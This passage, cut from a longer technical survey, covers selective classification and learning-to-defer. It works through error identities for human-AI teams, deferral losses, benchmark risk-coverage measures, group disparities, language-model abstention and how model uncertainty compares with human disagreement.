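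0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 93.6%

This is 2.4 points worse than the doctors alone, and the identity gives the same result: 0.8 × (0.97 − 1.00) = −0.024. The forecast is too high by c(1 − c)(H_A − H_D), or 3.2 points here. For a given difference between H_A and H_D, the error is largest when the model accepts half of the cases.

The model in this example has the same coverage and selective risk as the one in the screening programme, which would have been right on 62% of the declined scans and 90% of all scans. The team therefore beats the model alone by 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.62), or 3.6 percentage points. A developer who compares the team with the model will call the system a success, but a hospital where doctors used to read every scan will find that accuracy has fallen. The hospital might still accept the loss, since over 1,000 scans the team makes 24 extra errors and saves 800 readings, or about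 one extra error for every 33 readings saved. By the comparative rule, that is worthwhile if a reading costs more than 3% as much as an error.

### Estimating the two error rates separately

Nobody knows h(x) or m(x) for a new case, so developers estimate them from past cases that people have also answered. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Their method has five steps:

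1. Train a network to grade each photograph on a five-point scale of severity. Add up its probabilities for the three most severe grades, and refer the patient to a specialist if the sum is above a cut-off, set so that the network refers as many patients as the doctors do.
2. Train another network to predict whether doctors will disagree about a photograph, as an estimate of the human error rate.
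3. Train a third to predict whether the grading network will disagree with the doctors, as an estimate of the model's error rate.
4. Subtract the predicted model error from the predicted human error. The result is the *triage score*.
5. Give the photographs with the highest scores to the algorithm, divide the doctors' effort equally among the rest, and try different splits to find the best one.

Raghu and colleagues measured errors on photographs that several doctors had discussed and agreed how to grade. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time. The algorithm was wrong about 4% of the time when it decided every photograph, and the best triage lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Doctors had a lower chance of error than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs.

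Part of the improvement came from reallocating the doctors' effort. If the algorithm handles half of the photographs, each remaining photograph can receive two gradings instead of one without increasing the total number of gradings. In the identities, this raises H_D above the accuracy of a single doctor. A hospital that uses the saved time to cut costs would not get this part of the benefit.

Raghu and colleagues also tried ranking the photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone. This beat both the doctors and the algorithm working alone, but by less than ranking on both predicted error rates. Ordering by uncertainty put 35% of the photographs ahead of the algorithm's first error, compared with 44% for the triage score. A hospital that considers an algorithm's errors much worse than a doctor's might still automate the photographs ahead of that first error, though finding no errors in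 a sample doesn't prove there will be none among new patients.

Ranking by the true difference between the two error rates, which requires knowing the right answers, did much better than ranking by the predicted difference. The predictions use disagreement among doctors as an imperfect measure of how often doctors err. If every doctor misses the same faint sign, they agree, and the second network learns to treat such photographs as easy for people.

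### Training the model and the deferral together

A classifier trained on its own spreads its effort over all cases, including those that a person will end up deciding. Madras and colleagues instead trained the classifier as part of a system. For each case, their network produces a prediction and a probability π of passing the case on. The training loss for the case is

(1 − π) · (model's loss) + π · (decision-maker's loss)

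In use, the system defers a case to the decision-maker when π is above 0.5. Training raises π on cases where the decision-maker's past answers were better than the model's and lowers it where they were worse. Ordinary abstention training uses a fixed penalty in place of the decision-maker's loss.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend, and on health insurance records, predicting whether patients had other serious conditions. The decision-makers were neural networks given one extra piece of information. In one experiment, the researchers reversed 30% of the decision-maker's answers on younger defendants or on male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model. At every rate of deferral, the system that had learned to defer was more accurate than one that had learned only to abstain, because it sent the decision-maker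 fewer cases from the subgroup with reversed answers. The best systems were also more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

These results show that the method can find a weakness that depends on a recorded feature such as age. They provide less evidence about real judges and doctors. The extra information about defendants was whether they had reoffended violently, which reveals the answer for everyone who had.

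Mozannar and Sontag looked for a loss that leads to the comparative rule when the classifier has more than two classes. Counting the team's errors directly doesn't work, because the count changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no direction in which to improve. Their solution is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that training can minimise instead. They add "defer" to the list of classes, so that a network for ten kinds of picture has eleven outputs. The outputs are positive and add up to one. Write p_y for the output of the correct class and p_defer for the output of the extra one. The loss on a training example is

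−log p_y, if the person got the example wrong

−log p_y − log p_defer, if the person got it right

Training pushes the network towards the correct class in every case, and towards deferring only in cases the person got right.

To see why this produces the comparative rule, take many examples with the same input x. Let η_i be the share that belong to class i, and h the share that the person gets right. The average loss is then −Σ η_i log p_i − h log p_defer. Outputs that add up to one minimise such a sum when they are proportional to its weights, which here total 1 + h. So

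p_i = η_i / (1 + h)

p_defer = h / (1 + h)

The "defer" output is largest exactly when h is greater than every η_i, meaning the person is more likely to be right than the best possible classifier. If the model is right about a scan 80% of the time and the doctor 97%, the outputs for the two classes and "defer" are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49, so the system defers. If both are right 55% of the time, the outputs are 0.35, 0.29 and 0.35, so answering and deferring are tied.

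Mozannar and Sontag tested the loss with CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about fifty volunteers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Their simulated person gave a label drawn at random from those for the picture and was right 95.2% of the time. They used half of the pictures for training. Because the main CIFAR-10 training set has no such labels, they trained a network to predict the person's errors and used its predictions in place of the missing labels. They compared the result with a version of Raghu and colleagues' approach, which trains separate confidence scores for the model and the person and uses the answer of whichever has the higher score. The figures in the last column below are approximate because they are calculated from averages over ten random splits.

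| Method | Coverage | Model on accepted pictures | Team | Person on declined pictures (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Defer" as an extra class | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| Separate confidence scores | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 91.2% |

With separate scores, the team did no better than the simulated person alone so, by the identity, the model must have been about as accurate on the pictures it accepted as the person would have been. With the extra class, the model accepted fewer pictures and was about two points more accurate on them than the person would have been. Forecasting this team's accuracy from the person's average of 95.2% would have given 97.3%, which is a point too high.

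Joint training can help most when the classifier is too simple to do well on all cases. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, in which the person is perfect on the larger group and the model can draw only a straight boundary between classes. If the model is trained alone, its line is fitted to both groups and may separate the classes well in neither. Joint training can leave the larger group to the person and fit the line to the smaller one.

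In simulations of such populations, their loss beat separate confidence scores by 6.4 points on average, but only after they changed it to ignore the correct class on examples that the person got right. The original loss still made the model try to fit every example, and it only matched the separate scores. The formula is guaranteed to lead to the comparative rule only when the network can represent any function.

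### Later losses and several experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) review how researchers dealt with this weakness. A loss is *realizable-consistent* if minimising it always finds a classifier and deferral rule that make no errors, whenever the network can represent such a pair. In 2023 Mozannar and others proved that the 2020 loss lacks this property and proposed one that has it, but left open whether the new loss also leads to the comparative rule when the network can represent any function. A 2024 paper by Mao's group gave a family of losses with both properties.

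Mao and colleagues extend the results to several experts, who may be people or larger models, each with their own cost. They cover *single-stage* training, where developers train the classifier and the deferral rule together, and *two-stage* training, where the classifier is already fixed. In two-stage training, the classifier counts as one of the experts, and developers train only the rule that chooses between them. A hospital that buys a finished model can only use two-stage training, so it can't make the model specialise in the cases its doctors find hard.

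All of these methods treat the information available to each expert as fixed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose an expert and at most one source of extra information. Each expert and each source has a fee. The best choice is the pair with the lowest expected loss plus fees, and the system must choose before seeing what the source contains.

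Suppose a clinic pays a fee of 0.01 to consult a general radiologist or 0.05 to consult a specialist, and retrieving last year's scan costs 0.02.

| Expert and information | Chance of error | Fees | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General radiologist, new scan only | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| General radiologist, with last year's scan | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Specialist, new scan only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
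| Specialist, with last year's scan | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

If the clinic had to choose an expert before considering the old scan, it would pick the specialist, even though the cheapest option overall is the general radiologist with the old scan.

Montreuil and colleagues proved that the obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can select the wrong expert. In their example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. With an exponential loss, the training procedure compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks the second. The 0.90 penalty counts against the first expert even though the system would never request the advice.

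Treating every pair of expert and source as a separate class avoids this error, but it wastes data when the developers can afford only some of the sources for each training case. Montreuil and colleagues therefore use one expert without advice as a reference, since the developers know for every labelled case whether this expert was right. They estimate how often the reference fails, and how often each pair fails both when the reference succeeds and when the reference fails. If the reference fails 20% of the time, and a pair fails on 10% of the cases where the reference succeeds and 60% of those where it fails, the pair's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. In experiments on fact-checking and on buying sensitive personal data, this approach had the lowest average loss on development data at every fee they tried.

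Other recent work drops the assumption that the experts stay the same. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers systems that learn while in use. In one experiment, it divided the CIFAR-10H volunteers into three groups, made each group reliable on only four kinds of picture, and counted each question as 0.05 of an error. The system learned to send pictures to the more suitable groups. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose accuracy changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for asking a person depend on how busy the reviewers are.

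### Measuring the effect of deferral

A system's overall accuracy doesn't show how much deferral contributed to it. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, evaluate deferral the way doctors evaluate a new drug. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the answer is right if the person decides, and whether it is right if the model decides. The effect of deferring the case is the difference between them. As with a drug, this effect is hard to measure because evaluators can usually observe only one of the two outcomes.

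Developers can often run the model on declined cases anyway and record its suppressed answers. Averaging the differences between the person's and the model's accuracy on these cases gives H_D − M_D, the *average effect on the deferred cases*. By the second identity, multiplying this effect by the share of cases deferred gives the gain over the model alone. When the system deferred 10% of the pictures in Palomba and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10H, people were about 26.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on those pictures, which raised overall accuracy by about 2.65 points. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figure would think that deferral had little effect on the deferred pictures.

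The effect was also positive for hate speech and chest X-rays. For classifying photographs of galaxies, the estimates were positive when the system deferred 10% or 20% of the pictures, but too uncertain to rule out zero. When it deferred more than 30%, handing pictures to people made the answers worse.

Averages can hide differences between groups of patients. In the X-ray data, deferring a fifth of the cases improved accuracy on the deferred images of men by about 26 percentage points. The estimates for women were smaller, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that only men benefited from deferral, but the smaller and less certain estimates for women don't show that the effect was absent.

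Sometimes evaluators have only the person's answers on declined cases and only the model's answers on accepted ones. The system's owner may refuse to disclose the suppressed answers, or running the model may be expensive. In this situation, Palomba and colleagues use *regression discontinuity*, a method that economists use to study policies with a cut-off. It assumes that cases just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, although a person decides those on one side and the model decides those on the other. The evaluator fits a line to the accuracy on each side and measures the jump at the threshold.

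In the screening programme, suppose doctors are right on 93% of scans that score just under 0.90, and the model is right on 88% of those that score just over it. Deferring a scan at the threshold raises its chance of a right answer by about five points. If the doctors have time, the programme should raise the threshold and defer more scans. If the model were more accurate than the doctors at the threshold, the programme should defer fewer. Where asking a doctor takes no time or money, the best threshold is one where the doctors and the model are equally accurate, because the comparative rule then gives no reason to prefer either.

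In Palomba and colleagues' artificial data, the estimated jump followed this pattern. It was −36 points when the system deferred 80% of cases, close to zero at 50% to 60%, where accuracy peaked, and +49 points at 40%. In the real datasets, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because few test cases lie near any one threshold.

The method also gives no information about cases far from the threshold. It assumes that the accuracy of both the person and the model changes smoothly with the score. This assumption would fail if, for instance, the software gave every damaged scan a score of exactly 0.89. Evaluators can sometimes find evidence against the assumption, but they can't prove it.

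Neither approach measures H_A, the accuracy people would have had on the accepted cases. A hospital also needs that figure to know whether the team beats its doctors working alone. It can estimate H_A directly by having doctors read a random sample of the scans the model accepts.

### Testing the model and reviewers as one system

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the team equation to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its framework, READY, treats human review as part of the system being tested. An organisation sets how often the final result must be right, and the test searches for the cheapest way to divide the work that meets this target.

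Chatrath and colleagues' case study uses 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence, and a reviewer takes over if the confidence is below a threshold. Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the audits, aiming five points above the target accuracy to allow for chance, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its accuracy, not just the measured accuracy, reaches the target.

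Of the 16 agents tested, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits by itself and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of the audits, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The difference comes from how well each agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If reviewers received audits at random, they would have to review about 48% of them for either agent to reach the 81% the researchers aimed for.

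These figures rest on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, since nobody reviewed the audits for the study. No system could therefore exceed 90% accuracy, because no agent did better than that on the audits it kept at any threshold. They warn that reviewers' real accuracy may vary with the threshold, because the audits people receive may be harder than average. If reviewers were right on only 80% of those audits, overall accuracy would fall by 3.9 points with GPT-5.4 and by 3.0 points with Sonnet 5.

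READY therefore also calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system would still qualify. To check whether its staff meet that standard, a hospital would have to measure their accuracy on the audits the agent hands to them, because their average over all audits could overstate it.

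## Benchmark measurements: which cases models decline

A labelled test set gives the correct answer for every case, so developers can compute the model's error rate on the cases it would decline as well as on those it would accept. Most published measurements come from collections of photographs, and some come from tables of financial, medical and other records.

### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

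To draw a risk-coverage curve, a developer sorts the test cases by confidence score, highest first, and accepts them one at a time. After each step, she calculates the error rate among the cases accepted so far. Suppose a model classifies ten scans and gets those ranked second, ninth and tenth wrong. The error rate is 50% after two scans, 12.5% after eight and 30% after all ten.

| Scans accepted | Latest scan | Errors so far | Selective risk | Error on declined scans |
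|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | wrong | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | right | 1 | 33% | 29% |
| 4 | right | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 7 | right | 1 | 14% | 67% |
| 8 | right | 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 9 | wrong | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 30% | – |

The curve plots the fourth column against coverage. It always ends at the model's overall error rate, here 30%. If the score were unrelated to errors, the curve would stay at 30%, apart from chance variation. If the score ranked every correct reading above every mistake, the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then rise. The left end depends on very few cases, so a single confident mistake produces a spike. At 20% coverage, this model would do worse on the scans it accepts than on those it declines, but at 80% coverage it would decline only two scans, both of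 which it misread.

### Summarising the curve in one number

To compare many models by a single number, researchers usually use the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. In the example, the ten values average 22.4%. A lower area is better, and a developer can reduce it by making the model more accurate or by ranking the cases better.

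Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Suppose a different score for the same model puts the three misread scans in fifth, sixth and seventh place. The area improves, falling to 19.7%, even though the order is worse. Of the 21 possible pairs of a misread scan and a correctly read one, the original score ranks the correct scan higher in 15, and the new score does so in only 12. The area falls anyway because the misread scan in second place accounted for 86% of the original area. That scan adds a half to the error rate for the top two scans, a third for the top three, and so on down the list.

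Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, rather than only the accepted ones, and call the result the *generalised risk*. It is the term c·r in the accounting identity, or 24 out of 1,000 scans in the screening programme. Averaging it over all levels of coverage gives 12% for the original score and 15% for the new one, so the original score, which orders the cases better, now gets the better result. Each mistake counts in proportion to how many thresholds would let it through. The average is the share of all cases that the model would get wrong without anyone checking, averaged over thresholds. Selective risk is still the right figure for judging how far to trust an accepted answer once a programme has fixed its threshold.

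The choice of summary measure affects which methods look best. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to their measure changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the older area measure ranked one method above another that was both more accurate and better at ordering its answers. The more accurate method ranked lower because of a handful of very confident mistakes among its 446, mostly on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

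Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, also criticise the area, using the example of two imaginary models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. A scores better on the area, although an investor who acted only on B's predictions with a confidence of 0.6 would never lose. Galil and colleagues prefer two other measures. The first is the largest coverage at which the model reaches a required accuracy. The second is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A confidence score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The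 two scores in the ten-scan example have AUROCs of 15/21 = 0.71 and 12/21 = 0.57.

Traub and colleagues reject the AUROC as an overall measure because it ignores the model's accuracy. Model B has a perfect AUROC, but a hospital using such a model would have to send 60% of its scans to doctors. The investor and the hospital need different measures because the investor can skip the declined stocks, but the hospital must pay someone to read every declined scan.

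### Errors on accepted and declined pictures

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10, the network accepted 79% of the pictures and misclassified 0.9% of those. Its overall error rate implies that it would have misclassified about 27% of the pictures it declined. When it accepted 90%, the figures were 2.6% and about 40%. The estimates for declined pictures are approximate because the overall error rate comes from a slightly different set of pictures. Galil and colleagues plot a curve for a later network on CIFAR-10, which had an error rate of about 0.5% on the 80% of pictures it accepted. Its overall error rate was about 5%, which implies a rate of about 23% on the pictures it declined.

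ImageNet is harder, with 1,000 classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv reported the selective risk of the ResNet-50 network at six thresholds, using about 25,000 test pictures. Subtracting the errors at each threshold from those at the next gives the error rate within each band of confidence.

| Pictures, from most to least confident | Network's error (calculated) |
|---|---|
| First 26% | 1.6% |
| 26% to 49% | 8% |
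| 49% to 65% | 25% |
| 65% to 77% | 42% |
| 77% to 87% | 56% |
| 87% to 96% | 70% |

If the network accepts 65% of the pictures, it misclassifies 9.9% of those it accepts, and it would misclassify 55% of the next 31%. It misclassifies a quarter of the pictures in the third band, so the last ones it accepts are much riskier than the average suggests. Even in the lowest band, the network's first choice is right for about three pictures in ten.

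Galil and colleagues compared 523 published ImageNet classifiers in 2023. The best was a *vision transformer*, a network that splits a picture into patches and processes them together. At an error rate of 5%, it could accept 80% of the pictures, while the ResNet-50 of 2017 could accept about 49%. At an error rate of 1%, the transformer could accept 47%.

More accurate models weren't generally better at ranking their own answers. Across the 523 models, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.03. The large network EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than a small vision transformer and had a better area under its curve. Yet it couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while the small transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A developer who needs a system that is rarely wrong when it answers would therefore pick the wrong one of these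 two models by comparing overall accuracy.

Galil and colleagues found that the most reliable way to improve the ranking was *knowledge distillation*, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another. It usually helped even when the imitated network ranked its own answers poorly, which they could not explain. Temperature scaling also improved the ranking of most models, but it hardly changed the selective classification gap in Rabanser and Papernot's later tests on CIFAR-100. The difference may depend on whether scaling raises or lowers a model's confidence. In the ImageNet comparison, the models that benefited tended to be those whose confidence it raised, while those whose confidence it lowered tended to get worse.

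### Comparing methods of abstention

Those ImageNet results all use scores from ordinary networks, but researchers have also designed many networks specifically to abstain. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular records. Some methods add an "abstain" class to the network's outputs. Others, such as SelectiveNet, train a selection function alongside the classifier. The rest compute a score from a classifier's outputs.

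To compare results across easy and difficult tasks, they divided each method's selective risk by the error rate from always guessing the most common class on the same accepted cases. A value of 1 means the method does no better than this guess.

| Method, on datasets with three or more classes | At 99% coverage | At 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average of largest outputs | 0.182 | 0.117 |
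| Single network, largest output | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Score trained to minimise an approximation to the area | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Score trained to predict the classifier's loss | 0.256 | 0.256 |

Franc and colleagues proposed the two methods at the bottom, which learn a score from examples. Both have good theoretical support, but one of them gained nothing on this measure from declining 30% of the cases. Both set aside half of the training data for the score, which leaves less for the classifier.

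No method clearly won. At each level of coverage, 8 to 14 of the 18 were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The ensemble always had the best average rank, but the plain score, which is the largest output of a single ordinary network, came close. In Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 experiments, the ensemble also had the smallest gap for every network. Developers who can't train several networks therefore lose little by using the plain score, and have little evidence that a specialised design would serve them better.

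Pugnana and colleagues also checked whether the methods reached their target coverage, the share of cases they were supposed to accept. On datasets with two classes, the methods did so in only about 40% to 57% of trials. The shortfalls were usually small, and the best method came within two percentage points of the target in about 98% of trials. In a programme with 1,000 scans a month, a shortfall of two points would send 20 extra scans to doctors.

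### Unequal effects across groups

Selective risk can fall overall while rising for some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the model must detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed.

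On all five datasets, declining more cases raised the average accuracy on accepted cases. The results were much worse for the group on which the model was least accurate. When a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose and then fell as the model declined more cases. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, it fell steadily.

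The distribution of each group's confidence scores explains this result. Jones and colleagues rescale confidence so that it is zero when a two-class model gives each class a probability of 0.5. They define the *margin* of a case as its confidence if the model's answer is right, and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of 1, which corresponds to a higher class probability of about 0.88, the model declines every case with a margin between −1 and 1. It answers cases above 1 correctly and cases below −1 incorrectly. Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different means.

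| Mean margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Share accepted at threshold 1 | Accuracy on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The threshold removes the middle of each distribution and keeps the two tails. In the top row, the right-hand tail is much larger than the left, so nearly all the accepted answers are right. In the middle row, the tails are closer in size and accuracy rises less, which widens the gap between the two groups from 24 points to 27. In the bottom row, most of the accepted answers are confident errors. Jones and colleagues proved that for normal distributions and a broad family of other symmetric ones, raising the threshold always increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and always decreases it if it starts below.

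For the bottom group, the model misclassifies 68% of the cases it accepts and would misclassify 56% of those it declines, the reverse of the usual pattern. A doctor who receives only the declined cases would therefore not see the ones the model gets wrong more often.

Jones and colleagues tested whether the threshold itself treated groups unequally by comparing each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them among the groups at random. The real classifiers did worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst-performing group. As a remedy, the researchers trained models to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. With these models, declining cases raised every group's accuracy at roughly the same rate as in the hypothetical classifier, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The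 method requires a record of each training example's group, which hospitals often lack. The researchers measured only accuracy and left open whether it is fair for one group to wait for a person more often than another.

When the neglected group is a rare class, the developer has labels for it, because the class is what the model predicts. In 2026, Singh and colleagues tested a remedy based on *conformal prediction*, using 15 datasets in which one class is less common. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. The developer chooses how often the set must contain the true class, say 90%, and uses a labelled sample to find the cut-off that achieves this. If the set contains exactly one class, the system answers. Otherwise, it defers the case to a person.

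A single cut-off for all classes can meet its overall target while missing most or all of the rare class. If 20 of 1,000 sample scans are suspicious, a 90% target allows 100 misses, which could include all 20 suspicious scans. In the benchmark, the sets contained the true class for less than 1% of rare cases on the most unbalanced data. Calculating a separate cut-off for each class raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points. This should send more of the difficult rare cases to a reviewer, although other methods already decline to predict rare classes disproportionately often.

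### Language models that should decline to answer

A language model can abstain the way an image classifier does if developers compute a confidence score and set a threshold. In Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, selecting audits for human review by the agents' stated confidence required fewer reviews than selecting them at random.

A language model can also abstain by replying that it can't answer. This matters most for questions that have no correct answer, since any definite reply is wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Some questions have answers that nobody knows, and some omit a necessary detail, such as the child's weight when a parent asks about a medicine dose. Others rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement, or concern facts that have changed since the model's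 training.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining problems that have no solution. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves performance on difficult problems, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers. The researchers tested the leading models of mid-2025 and earlier, so their figures may not hold for current models.

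*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined why reasoning models answer problems that can't be solved. It found that the models' internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, but that they often fail to abstain when it isn't, and it proposed a method to correct this. If the finding is general, developers may be able to measure a model's confidence from its internal activity even when its reply sounds certain. Rabanser and Papernot's second network similarly predicted errors on images from the main network's features.

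Unanswerable questions also differ in what a person can do with them. A pharmacist who receives the question about the medicine can ask for the child's weight, and a librarian can look up a fact that has changed. If nobody knows the answer, a person can only say so, which the model could have done itself. A benchmark that measures only whether the model abstained scores all three cases as equal successes.

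### Limits of labelled test sets

Benchmarks count any prediction that differs from the label as an error. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident mistakes on CIFAR-10 and often found that the label was wrong or that another label would also have been reasonable. Such cases distort the measured risk most at low error rates. In the screening programme, suppose that 1% of the labels on accepted scans are wrong and that the model reads those scans correctly. Eight of the 24 errors counted among the 800 accepted scans would then be labelling errors, and the true selective risk would be 2% instead of 3%. An ambiguous scan with a single label causes a similar problem, because a defensible reading counts as an error if it differs from the label.

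Most of these tests are also limited because no person decides the declined cases. Singh and colleagues calculated the cost of human review, but they simulated the reviewers, either as perfect or with a fixed error rate. For the team identities, a benchmark supplies the model's accuracy on accepted cases (M_A) and declined cases (M_D), but not the person's accuracy on either. ResNet-50 misclassified about 70% of the pictures in the lowest band of confidence, but that figure doesn't show how many of them people would label correctly.

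## Comparisons: are the model's hard cases also hard for people?

Researchers test whether a model's hard cases are also hard for people by asking many people to label each case and measuring how much their labels differ. They then check whether the model is more uncertain on the cases where people disagree most.

### Measuring human disagreement

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created the CIFAR-10H labels by asking 2,571 paid workers to sort 200 pictures each into ten classes, as quickly and accurately as possible. They collected 511,400 labels, or about 51 per picture. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which made them useful for studying disagreement, because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of everyday objects.

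The usual measure of disagreement is the *entropy* of the votes. If p_i is the share of votes for class i, and there are K classes, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln K

Dividing the entropy of the votes by ln K, where K is the number of classes, gives a scale from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the votes are spread evenly over all the classes. Suppose ten people choose among eight expressions for a photograph of a face, and seven choose "surprise" and three choose "fear". The normalized entropy is (0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204) / 2.079 = 0.29.

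| Ten votes among eight classes | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.29 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 0.52 |

People can be unsure of a label without disagreeing about it. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that if every person is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, they all vote the same way and the entropy of their votes is zero. People can also disagree confidently. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked people whether a sentence follows from a text or a picture. When five people split three to two, their average confidence was still about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed. Even when people agree, they can all be making the same mistake.

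Most studies report a correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the cases, while the Pearson correlation compares the values themselves. A threshold on confidence also uses only the order, so the Spearman correlation is more relevant to abstention.

### Eight models on two collections of images

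In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared people with eight image classifiers from three families of networks. They used the 10,000 pictures of CIFAR-10H and 3,572 small grey test photographs of faces from FER+. Up to ten people had assigned each face one of eight expressions. They trained the networks on the original single labels for CIFAR-10H and on the label that most people chose for FER+.

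The Spearman correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight networks raised it only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57. How often the eight networks predicted different classes correlated no better with human disagreement, at 0.32 and 0.42.

Singh and Pakrashi also sorted the images by whether all the people agreed and whether all the models agreed.

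| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, models agree | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People agree, models divide | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People divide, models agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People divide, models divide | 13.9% | 38.5% |

When the models disagreed, people also disagreed on 85% of those CIFAR-10H pictures and 88% of those faces. But people also disagreed on about 60% of the images in each collection on which all eight models agreed. Disagreement among models is therefore some evidence that people will disagree, but agreement is poor evidence that people will agree.

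The researchers then accepted only images on which the models' average confidence was above 0.95. They concluded that this threshold does little to remove ambiguity, because human entropy on the accepted images was still 0.057 for CIFAR-10H and 0.156 for FER+. The accounting identity applies to any average, so it can also be used to calculate the entropy on the declined images.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
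|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| Human entropy, all images | 0.075 | 0.247 |
| Human entropy, accepted images | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Human entropy, declined images (calculated) | 0.17 | 0.33 |

People disagreed about three times as much on the declined CIFAR-10H pictures as on the accepted ones, and about twice as much on the declined FER+ faces. So even though the correlations are modest, a person who receives only declined images gets a more disputed set. But the accepted CIFAR-10H pictures account for about 64% of the disagreement in that dataset, because there are so many of them. The accepted FER+ faces account for 31%.

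### How much one stray vote matters

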